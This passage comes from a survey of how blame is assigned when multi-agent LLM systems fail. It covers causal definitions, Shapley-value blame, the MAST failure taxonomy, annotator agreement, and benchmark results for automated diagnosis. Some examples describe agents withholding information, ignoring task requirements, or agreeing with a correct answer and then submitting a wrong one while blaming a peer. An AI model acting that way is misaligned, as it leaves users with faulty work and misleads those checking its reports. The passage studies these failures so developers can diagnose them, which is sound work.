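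Holding actions fixed can also produce odd results, because agents react to one another. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this and poisons the wine. If the assassin's action is held fixed, the bodyguard could have saved the victim by putting the antidote in the wine, so the Halpern–Pearl definition counts his choice as a cause of the death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. The paper's definition excludes the bodyguard's choice by requiring that $A$ and $W$ together contain nothing superfluous.

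Such definitions rarely give a developer one step to fix. In simulated rounds of the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions each, most rounds had at least 13 actual causes, because combinations of actions also count as causes. The definitions also require a full model of how each action would have affected the others, and when agents behave randomly, the data alone may not determine that model. *AUDITA* (2026) applies the Halpern–Pearl definition to multi-agent systems but computes it only over slices of an incident, because the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as cases grow.

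### Two errors that do harm only together

The original hospital case is an example of this. The omission would have been harmless if the reviewer agent had caught it, and the careless approval would have been harmless if the summary had been complete. Each mistake passes the but-for test, so either can correctly be called the cause.

Wang tried to avoid ambiguity about the cause by inserting a single bug into each scenario. But 12 of the 28 scenarios in which AGENTTRACE ranked the wrong step first still had several plausible causes, such as a bad search query followed by an overly strict filter.

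Dividing blame by how much each agent could have improved the result alone can assign more blame than the actual shortfall, or none at all. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, tested this method on simulated agents, scoring their average performance rather than single runs. Four agents had to choose between two levels of a graph. They earned a reward only if at least $m$ of them chose the lower level, and all four always chose the upper one. With $m=1$, any agent could have fixed the problem alone, so each received the full blame, and the total was four times the actual shortfall. With $m=2$, no agent could have fixed it alone, so none received any blame.

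The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, avoids both outcomes. It adds the participants one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference that each one makes. In the hospital, neither the omission nor the approval does harm alone, but whichever is added second completes the overdose. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each gets half the blame. In the graph experiment, each of the four agents gets a quarter of the blame for any $m$.

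Shah estimates Shapley values by rerunning agents. He tested his program on an artificial three-step process in which the first two steps fail only together. It assigned those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third a value close to zero. The total was 0.909, and the exact value is 0.91. This confirms that the program calculates correctly when the causal structure is simple and known, a condition that hospitals don't meet.

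### When experts dispute the correct action

Zhang and colleagues' test requires replacing the mistake with a correct action, but the formula doesn't specify what that action is. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts that they began by writing code. The analysts therefore blame different steps, and both have a reasonable case. Experts in the study disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

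Therefore, In and colleagues replace the single answer with a set of pairs $(t_k, r_k)$, where $t_k$ is a step and $r_k$ is the reason for blaming it. This implies less false certainty than a forced choice, and a developer can check the reasons, but the pairs don't show which step to change.

The operator can prevent some disputes by specifying in advance what each agent must do. One doctor might say that the specialist agent should have reported the eGFR, while another might say that laboratory values don't belong in a summary and the pharmacist agent should have looked it up. If the hospital's written instructions require the eGFR in every summary, omitting it at step 2 was a mistake regardless of what either doctor prefers.

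### A task no agent could have done

Suppose that nobody ever measured the patient's kidney function, and that the system can neither order a test nor hand the case to a person. No correction to a single step produces a safe order, so Zhang and colleagues' definition and Wang's identify no step as the cause. Chen and colleagues' formula selects the earliest step from which every continuation fails. Here that is step 1, which is a bad answer because it means the triage agent is at fault only because it acted first.

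Sometimes a system fails because its designers gave it a task it couldn't do. Current benchmarks make this cause hard to record. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to name a single agent as the cause even if none had made an obvious mistake, and gave the language models they tested the same instruction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many failures stem from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step may not make the run succeed.

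### Cause and responsibility

An agent can cause a failure without being responsible for it. If the software never gave the specialist agent the kidney result, the agent could not have included it in the summary, even though including it would have prevented the overdose. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that responsibility may depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it did. Responsibility may also depend on the agent's role, which is why Chen and colleagues' rule is partly about responsibility.

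Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed a numerical *degree of responsibility*. For a cause $A$ with fixed actions $W$, an agent's degree is the number of its actions in $A$ divided by the total number of actions in $A$ and $W$. If an agent takes part in several causes, its degree is the highest of these values. The specialist and reviewer agents in the original case each get a degree of 1, because each mistake is a cause by itself. In the case with the decimal slip and no reviewer agent, the specialist and pharmacist agents get ½ each. The degrees needn't add up to 1, because they aren't shares of the blame.

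Degrees of responsibility can also be lower for an agent that would have made more mistakes. The agent that would have repeated its refund in step 6 gets a degree of ½ for the refund in step 4, while an agent that would have erred only once gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) change the calculation so that an agent's readiness to make more mistakes can't reduce its responsibility.

No way of dividing blame has every property one might want. In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that four reasonable requirements can't all hold at once:

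- the blame adds up to the whole shortfall;
- agents that contribute equally get equal blame;
- an agent that never makes a difference gets none;
- an agent never gets more blame for performing better while the others stay the same.

The Shapley value violates the last one. In a simulation where one agent could override another's moves, the overriding agent's blame wasn't lowest when it had the most accurate picture of its partner. A company that used Shapley values to score its suppliers could therefore penalise one for improving.

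The same paper proposes that, when the evidence is incomplete, an agent should never receive more blame merely because investigators don't know exactly how the agents behave. This follows the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the simulations, calculating blame from a best guess about the agents' behaviour typically over-blamed an agent, more so as uncertainty grew. Assigning only the minimum blame compatible with the evidence avoided this, but left more of the failure unexplained. An investigator with an output-only trace of the hospital run has to choose between these methods. By Blackstone's standard, the specialist agent gets no blame for the omission until somebody establishes that it received the kidney result.

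## What experts find when they read failed traces

Every definition of a cause in the previous section requires someone to read the trace and decide which actions were mistakes. Researchers have had people do this for several collections of failed runs, either to classify the failures or to identify the agent and step at fault.

### How the MAST categories came about

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later papers have used.

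Six experts read 150 traces from five open-source frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents playing programmers and reviewers. HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing code, AppWorld's agents operate mock versions of everyday apps, and AG2 is a general toolkit, used here to run agents that solve maths problems. The experts started without a list of expected failures. They labelled whatever went wrong, compared labels across systems, and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on the analysis.

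Three experts then tested whether they could apply the resulting categories consistently. They labelled five traces independently, argued over the differences, rewrote the definitions and tried again with another five. After three rounds, and about ten hours spent on resolving disagreements, they reached a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

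$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of judgements on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The agreement of 0.88 is high, but it comes from people who had just negotiated the definitions with one another. A later round was a fairer test because it used two general-purpose multi-agent systems, OpenManus and Magentic-One, that had not been used to develop the categories, and agreement in that round was 0.79.

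OpenAI's o1 model, however, labelled most of the final dataset, which contains 1,642 traces from the seven frameworks. The paper's overview marks 210 traces as human-annotated, but the text describes only 21, which three experts each labelled. The published shares of each failure are therefore based mostly on o1's labels.

On traces that experts had also labelled, o1 matched them on 94% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures they had marked, and they hadn't marked 17% of the failures it reported. These figures imply that the experts marked only about 16% of the possible labels, so kappa is a better guide than the match rate, because a program that never reported a failure would have matched the experts on about 84% of judgements.

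### Fourteen kinds of failure

MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories. *System design* covers failures that reflect how developers set up the agents and their instructions, *inter-agent misalignment* covers breakdowns in coordination, and *task verification* covers poor checking of the result.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
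| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
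| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The percentages are shares of all the labels, since they add up to 100% and a run can have several labels. Repeated steps therefore make up 15.7% of labels, not of runs. Cemri and colleagues give counts for 400 runs with open-source models, 327 of which contained repeated steps.

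In one example of repetition, HyperAgent's planner wrote that it would find the root cause of a plotting bug, and later repeated the statement word for word. A failure to stop looks similar to an observer. An AG2 agent correctly explained that a maths problem about ribbon lacked the numbers needed to solve it, but its partner kept telling it to continue.

A user asked ChatDev to write a Wordle game, in which players guess a five-letter word. The user wanted a new random word each day and ruled out a fixed word bank, but ChatDev's program still used a fixed list.

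Verification can fail even when an agent has been given the correct answer. In one problem, a painter has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five. One agent calculated that he needed another 14 hours, then received another agent's correct answer of 49. It reviewed that answer with a stated confidence of 10 out of 10 and agreed that the calculation should give 49, but still said the other agent had made an arithmetic error and submitted 14. In another case, ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess.

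The boundary between acting against one's own reasoning and withholding information is much less clear. In two of the paper's examples, HyperAgent's navigator, which searches the code, worked out a fix but sent the planner only the relevant code. Cemri and colleagues classified the first as acting against its own reasoning and the second as both withholding information and disobeying its role. The specialist agent's omission in the hospital case would presumably count as withholding information, the rarest mode in the table with a share of 0.85%. Because the boundary is so uncertain, that figure is weak evidence that such omissions are rare.

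The reviewer agent's approval would count as incorrect checking. MAST would give the hospital run both labels without identifying either mistake as the cause. This avoids the dispute over causation, but a developer still wouldn't know where to start.

Developers can still use the categories to find repairs. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended discussions before all the requirements had been covered. Rewriting the role instructions so that only senior agents could end a discussion raised the success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25% to 34.4%. Looping the work back until the chief technology officer approved it raised the rate to 40.6%. These are gains of only three and five tasks, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

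### Why the shares don't carry over to other systems

The proportions depend heavily on which systems the researchers ran. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 produced 83% of the 1,642 traces, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus produced 30 each. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many verification failures. ChatDev's separate testing and review phases may account for the difference.

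The runs also used old models, all released between 2023 and early 2025: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. The weakest, CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, disproportionately affects the shares because bad runs receive more labels. Its 200 runs averaged 6.9 labels each, compared with 2.5 for the 200 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder.

Many successful runs in the dataset also contain labelled failures. Cemri and colleagues conclude that runs often succeed despite faulty checking, but they call withholding information and not recognising when to stop "fatal" because these failures appear almost only in failed runs. But the percentages they report are consistent with a sample of 30 runs per framework. If that was the sample, withholding information appeared in only one failed run each of ChatDev and MetaGPT.

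Newer evidence, however, links incorrect checking to failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST failure modes to its own agents running on three newer models. Incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps differed far less between failed and successful runs, at 71% and 59% with Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because some repetition is a normal part of exploring a problem. A developer who looked only at how common each failure was might spend weeks removing repetition and fix few runs.

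None of the 2026 studies here repeats the original count with human readers and a comparable mix of systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives category shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for MAST, based on just over 200 traces. These figures seem to come from an earlier version of the same project, so their modest difference from the current shares is weak evidence about newer models. *MAESTRO* (2026) finds that different models fail in characteristic ways. If so, the overall shares would probably change with each generation of models, even if the categories remained useful.

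### Newer collections and what they add

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymFail, the closest thing to a human-labelled update. The collection was built from 536 failed runs of AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. All the systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and worked on web tasks such as finding information or changing something on a site.

SymFail condenses MAST into four categories. Annotators assigned every category that applied and then chose a main one:

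- an unresolved problem during the run, which the agents carried on past (203 runs, or 38%);
- a mismatch between plan, action and outcome (139 runs, or 26%);
- a violated requirement (125 runs, or 23%);
- repetition without progress (69 runs, or 13%).

Repetition is the smallest group here, although it ranks first in the MAST table. The difference could equally be due to better models, the web tasks, or the rule that each run has one main category. For example, an agent that repeats itself because a page won't load fits two of the four descriptions.

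Unlike MAST, SymFail also records where each failure occurred. The annotators marked the earliest point in the run where the trace showed an error a developer could act on, and gave their evidence. Developers can therefore use the labels to test repairs as well as to count failures.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their own information private. The frameworks behind MAST instead run their agents inside one shared process. Some failures in the newer taxonomy have no MAST counterpart, such as when an agent never discovers that another one has the ability it needs. The taxonomy also omits three MAST modes, including repeated steps, because they presuppose a shared process. If the hospital bought its specialist and reviewer agents from different companies, this taxonomy might describe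 their failures better than MAST does.

### What it costs to read a trace

Identifying the agent and step at fault takes a long time. Three experts in AI agents spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours annotating 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues' Who&When collection, a combined average of about 27 minutes per failure. When an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the sites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

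At that rate, experts would spend about nine hours reading each day's 20 wrong cases from the system in the earlier example. A team would have to read a sample, or group similar failures and read a few from each group.

Zhang and colleagues used only 30 randomly chosen runs of Magentic-One on GAIA because the long logs were hard to annotate. Their collection therefore contains fewer of the runs that are hardest to diagnose.

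A language model is much cheaper than an expert. The o1 annotator cost an average of $1.80 per trace, ranging from $0.37 for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus. But it only had to identify which kinds of failure appeared somewhere in the run, which is easier than finding the step that caused the outcome.

### How far readers agree

The three Who&When experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They voted on one another's uncertain cases, with some disagreement, and discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded. Only one expert read each log in the first round, so this procedure doesn't measure how often two experts would agree if they labeled the same trace independently. If an expert was confident but wrong, the mistake could be caught only in the final round, when a second expert reviewed the existing labels.

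Chen and colleagues report *Krippendorff's alpha* for the first round of annotation of TraceElephant, their collection of 220 failures with full traces. This measure compares the annotators' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and 1 again means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, so the annotators disagreed about the step roughly 36% as much as they would have by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and accepted no less than 0.667 for tentative ones. By that standard, the step labels were not reliable until the annotators had discussed them. Chen and colleagues also say that the annotators divided the traces evenly among themselves, so it is unclear how many traces the two figures cover.

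The procedure for SymFail is easier to interpret. Three annotators labelled every run independently, and a fourth reviewed their work and made the final decision. Agreement on the main category was 0.62 on *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for three or more people. This is well below the 0.88 for MAST, although SymFail has far fewer categories to confuse. The gap may be partly because SymFail's annotators had to rank failures to choose a main category, whereas MAST's could list several.

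The three annotators agreed more often about where the failure occurred. All three chose the same point in the run in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and the failures cluster near the start. In 71% of the runs, only two or three recorded events came before the chosen point. Annotators who knew this pattern could agree fairly often without studying the trace closely.

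The final labels are the fourth annotator's judgement, informed by the first three annotators' labels. In 113 of the 536 runs (21%), the fourth annotator removed a category that at least one of the others had assigned or added one that none of them had.

A group's majority verdict can be informative even when its members often disagree. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled the same multi-agent runs on several dimensions. On one dimension, they agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of 0.398), yet an automated judge agreed with their majority vote at 0.707. The paper's preferred explanation is that the experts saw much the same thing but set different thresholds for calling it a failure, and voting averaged out those differences.

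Agreement also depends on how the researchers ask the question. The experts in the study by In and colleagues could choose between different repairs. Luan and colleagues asked for the earliest actionable point, which removes some of that choice and produces more consistent labels, but a developer may still prefer to repair something later in the run.

### What the labels can't tell a hospital or a bank

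Nearly all of these runs come from benchmarks of programming exercises, maths problems and web searches, chosen partly because someone can check the answers. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks can't capture the full range of failures in deployed systems. Cemri and colleagues considered Manus, a commercial agent platform, for their dataset but left it out because such platforms may not give outsiders access to full traces.

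TraceElephant's annotators had at least a year's experience developing and debugging multi-agent systems, and SymFail's had backgrounds in software engineering. That expertise suits a bug in a plotting library, and anyone can check the painter's hours. But an engineer reading the hospital trace might see an eGFR of 24 disappear from a summary and not realize that it matters. A pharmacist would notice at once, though she might not know which part of the system to repair. A hospital would probably need both to read the trace together, which would raise the cost per failure and might lower agreement between annotators.

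Label errors also limit how accurately any automated method can be measured. If 15% of the labels in a collection are wrong, a method that always finds the true cause will score 85%, and a worse method could beat it by imitating the annotators' mistakes. In SymFail, two of the three independent annotators, picked at random, chose the same point in about 81% of runs, so an expert marked against a colleague's answers would score about 81%. Labels that people have discussed and revised should be better than this, but nobody knows by how much, because unanimous experts can still be wrong. Automated methods so far score well below 81% on naming the step, so label errors aren't yet their main obstacle, but these errors do make small differences between methods hard to interpret.

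Researchers can plant an error at a known step so that experts don't have to read the trace to find it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows why this is risky. In two systems from one benchmark built this way, a simple classifier found the planted error in 95–100% of runs, even though it read each step's reasoning in isolation and so couldn't have noticed contradictions between steps. The planted errors had recognisable wording, which real failures may lack. On another benchmark, a classifier of the same general type found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of the failures that agents had produced on their own.

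## How well software identifies the failing agent and step

Experts needed about 27 minutes to diagnose each failed run in the Who&When collection, so researchers have tried using language models instead. They often score the models against the experts' labels.

### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected from 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and each contributed one *generated* run. The other 58 runs, called *hand-crafted*, come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and open files. Nobody planted errors in either group.

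The hand-crafted runs average 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the generated runs, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). The agents in both groups ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their mistakes may not resemble those of newer agents.

A diagnosis method receives the question and the log, and in some tests also the correct answer. It must name one agent and one step. Random guessing would find the right agent in 29.1% of generated runs and 12.0% of hand-crafted runs, and the right step in 19.1% and 4.2%, respectively.

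### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three simple methods. In the *all-at-once* method, the model reads the entire log in one prompt and names the failing agent and step. On the hospital run, the prompt would include both the summary and the filed order, so the model could work backwards from the excessive dose.

The *step-by-step* method shows the model one more step at a time, asks whether the latest step contains a mistake, and stops at the first "yes". To diagnose the hospital run correctly, the model would have to accept the triage and then flag the summary before seeing any dose. A false alarm ends the search, which is a serious weakness on long logs. If a model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it has a 28% chance of reaching step 26 without a false alarm.

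In *binary search*, a model chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, splits that half in two, and repeats until one step is left. A 52-step log takes about six rounds. A model that picks the right half 80% of the time would find the right step in about 26% of such logs, because a single wrong choice discards the half that contains it.

### Results in 2025

The table gives the results for GPT-4o, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer. The last column gives the average number of tokens used on a hand-crafted run.

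| Method | Agent, generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, generated | Step, hand-crafted | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step-by-step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |

The paper's best-known figures are 53.5% agent accuracy and 14.2% step accuracy, each averaged over the two groups of runs. No single method achieved both; the agent figure comes from the all-at-once method and the step figure from the step-by-step method.

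On generated runs, the all-at-once method identified the failing step less accurately than random guessing. On hand-crafted runs, GPT-4o's best step accuracy with a basic method was 8.77%, using the step-by-step method without being given the correct answer. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 13.79% on the hand-crafted runs. A combined method, which used all-at-once to name the agent and then checked only that agent's steps, raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 12.28% but used 149,177 tokens per run. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, the step accuracy of all three basic methods fell to nearly zero.

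### Results in 2026

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 63 generated runs and 28 hand-crafted ones, about half of the benchmark. The intervals below are calculated from those sizes.

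| Measure | Best model | Score | Runs correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, generated | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.38% | 33 of 63 | 40–64% |
| Step, hand-crafted | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.29% | 11 of 28 | 24–58% |
| Agent, generated | Claude Opus 5 | 66.67% | 42 of 63 | 54–77% |
| Agent, hand-crafted | Claude Opus 5 | 82.14% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models reliably. GPT-5.6 Terra leads by only one run on the generated runs, as does Claude Opus 4.8 on the hand-crafted ones. The highest of five noisy scores also tends to overstate how well that model performs.

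The 28 hand-crafted runs may be easier than the full set. Zheng and colleagues report that they average 29 steps, while Luo and colleagues report an average of 51.6 for the full set. Either the 28 runs leave out the longest ones or the two teams count steps differently.

Luo and colleagues used all 184 runs and gave every method the correct answer. They compared their own method, CoLFA, with ten others on two smaller models, and with five of those ten on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Among the five, A2P and CORRECT read the log in a single pass, as all-at-once does, but A2P also guides the model's reasoning and CORRECT supplies patterns from past errors. RAFFLES and DeepDebug re-examine suspicious steps. The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 were as follows.

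| Method | Step, generated | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, all runs | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 39.7% | 3.4% | 65.8% | 12,400 |
| A2P | 50.0% | 29.3% | 66.3% | 13,300 |
| CORRECT | 47.6% | 32.8% | 66.3% | 33,600 |
| RAFFLES | 47.6% | 36.2% | 64.1% | 53,500 |
| DeepDebug | 47.6% | 20.7% | 57.1% | 21,000 |
| CoLFA | 52.4% | 32.8% | 69.6% | 10,700 |

The all-at-once row shows that a better model alone doesn't ensure better results. With that method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in only 2 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, no better than GPT-4o. With A2P's instructions, it found the right step in 17. Luo and colleagues ran the model without extended thinking, so a model that reasons at length might depend less on the instructions.

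CoLFA found the failing step in 85 of the 184 runs and RAFFLES in 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the two smaller models, the confidence intervals for CoLFA's lead over the next best method include zero. CoLFA has a clearer advantage in token use, reaching about the same accuracy as RAFFLES with a fifth of the tokens.

### Longer runs

A production system can easily run for more than 52 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 human-labelled failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as travel planning and software repair. Some of the runs involve only one agent. Using the same model, five existing methods found the right step in 30.4–36.4% of Who&When runs but in 2.8–13.2% of LongRCA Bench runs. Length may not be the only reason for the drop, because the tasks and systems also differ.

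The team's own method reached 24.1%. It summarises the log in segments to find suspicious steps, checks the original text of those steps, and looks up the instruction the agent was following. If the instruction already contained the error, the method identifies the step that issued it as the source of the failure.

The team's method named the right agent in 51.1% of runs, only 10.8 percentage points more than the 40.3% it would score by always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task. CoLFA did about as well, with 23.6% for the step and 52.3% for the agent. The labels are less certain on runs this long, because pairs of annotators initially chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

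### What a model's activations reveal

All these scores depend on what a model writes when asked for the failing step. Zheng and colleagues also looked inside seven small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to see whether the models contained information that their answers left out.

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Zheng and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of every step. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate failing steps from the rest. On a new run, the probe scores every step and predicts that the highest-scoring one is the failing step.

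The probes identified the right step more often than the best of three prompting methods for every model, on both generated and hand-crafted runs. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, step accuracy on generated runs was 14.3% with prompting and 47.6% with probes. On hand-crafted runs, it was 7.1% with prompting and 28.6% with probes. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

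The experiment doesn't fully support that name. The probes were trained on labelled failures, while the prompted models were given none, so a probe might have picked up how failing steps in this benchmark tend to be worded or where they tend to occur. Xu and Gao's tests give a reason to suspect this, because a similar probe on another Qwen model found 77.8% of planted errors but only 30.9% of natural failures, whereas GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural failures from the log alone.

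The choice of probe could also inflate the scores. Zheng and colleagues trained dozens of probes per model, at two places in every layer. If they used the test runs to choose the best one, its score would be too high, especially with only 28 runs.

They then tried to get the information into the model's answer with a technique they call *grafting*. It uses *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Using labelled runs, the researchers picked up to five heads that focused most reliably on the failing step and up to five that most influenced which step number the model wrote. On a new run, the software takes a vote among the first group to choose a step, then adjusts the second group to favour that step's number.

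Grafting also beat the best prompt on step accuracy in every case, raising the same Qwen model's score from 14.3% to 30.2% on generated runs. This is better evidence than the probes that the information was already in the model, because grafting selects existing parts of the model and trains no new classifier. But on hand-crafted runs, the same model's agent accuracy was only 32.1% with grafting, compared with 64.3% with the best prompt.

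The best probe on a small model comes close to GPT-5.6 Terra on generated runs. This could help a hospital that wants to diagnose failures on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. The hospital would first need labelled failures from its own system. An expert would take about 90 hours to label 200 of them, at 27 minutes each.

Another method, MASPrism, also uses signals it collects before a model generates any text. Skipping the written answer saves few tokens. Luo and colleagues found that input made up more than 86% of the tokens in every method they measured on their two smaller models.

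### Models trained to find errors

Developers can also train the whole model for the task. AgenTracer, built on the open 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, reads a run and names the failing step along with its reasoning. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on about 2,500 failed runs labelled with the failing step. They got the labels by replaying failed runs with corrections and planting faults in other runs. Labelling that many runs by hand would have taken more than 1,100 hours at the Who&When experts' pace.

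Training a model on planted errors is risky because it may learn to spot traces of the planting instead of the errors themselves. Xu and Gao trained two Qwen models on runs of an agent that plays text games, each with one planted error. The trained models found the error in at least 99.7% of runs, 41 percentage points more than GPT-4.1. But in 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the error because of how the benchmark's makers had planted it. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4.

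The trained models had apparently learned to look for where the reasoning stopped. Xu and Gao didn't test AgenTracer, which may not have this problem. A hospital considering any trained model should still test it first on natural failures from its own system, because a score on runs like the training data would not reveal the problem.

### Following an error through the run

In a long log, the steps relevant to a failure may be separated by a lot of unrelated work. Some methods therefore work out which steps depended on which before judging which agent and step failed.

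*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for most of the diagnosis. It first maps how steps used earlier instructions and results, then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what later steps did with it, and compares the candidate steps. In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. An agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 as the failure, as the experts had.

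Using the GLM-5.2 model, DeFA found the right step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links between them, step accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the links seem to contribute a good deal. They help less on long runs. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

The same experiment shows that exact step accuracy can understate how well a simple method works. All-at-once named the exact step in only 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%, while DeFA's figures were 52.7% and 57.1%. A near miss is almost as useful as an exact answer to an engineer who reads the neighbouring steps anyway.

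Wider margins are a weaker test of accuracy because most Who&When runs are short. All-at-once came within three steps of the failing step in 68.5% of runs and DeFA did in 71.7%, but two steps picked at random from a nine-step run are within three steps of each other 63% of the time.

CoLFA finds its links without a language model. It works backwards from the final result, searching for handoffs and for distinctive numbers, identifiers and quotations that recur in different steps. It then sends a model a single request containing the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline. This explains its low cost, but it can miss a link if an agent rephrases what it received. It would also work poorly in the hospital case, where the problem is a number that doesn't recur.

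Three groups (Deng et al.; Luo et al.; Zhang, Feng et al.) each find that their own method is the most accurate. None of them tests either of the other two methods, so it's unclear which of the three is best.

### How AGENTTRACE ranks suspects

Wang's AGENTTRACE scored by far the highest on multi-agent failures of any method here. It ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 constructed scenarios, without using a language model during diagnosis.

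It first turns the log into the kind of graph described earlier. In Wang's scenarios, 61% of the links are *sequential*, connecting one agent's successive actions, while 27% are *communication* links and 12% are *data dependency* links.

The program then searches backwards from the step where the error surfaced. It collects every step with a direct link to that one, then every step with a link to those, and so on for up to ten rounds. The average graph has only about 11 steps, so this search probably rules out few of them and leaves most of the narrowing to the ranking.

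Each candidate gets five scores between 0 and 1, and the program adds them up with fixed weights:

$$\text{score} = 0.70\,P + 0.20\,S + 0.05\,C + 0.03\,F + 0.02\,E$$

- $P$ is the step's position in the run.
- $S$ is its place in the structure of the graph, such as how many links enter and leave it.
- $C$ is its content, including words such as "error" and "maybe".
- $F$ is the flow of work, for example whether a new agent took over.
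- $E$ is how confident the agent said it was.

Wang chose the weights by trying combinations on 50 further scenarios.

The hospital run shows how the ranking works. Each agent acts once, so there are no sequential links. Four communication links join the steps in order. Two data links are also present, because the reviewer agent checks the dose against the summary from step 2 and the coordinator agent files the dose from step 3. The error surfaces at step 5. The table omits the three smallest scores, and depth is the number of links on the shortest route from step 1.

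| Step | Links to the error | Depth | $P$ | $S$ | $0.70P + 0.20S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, triage | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 2, specialist | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 3, pharmacist | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
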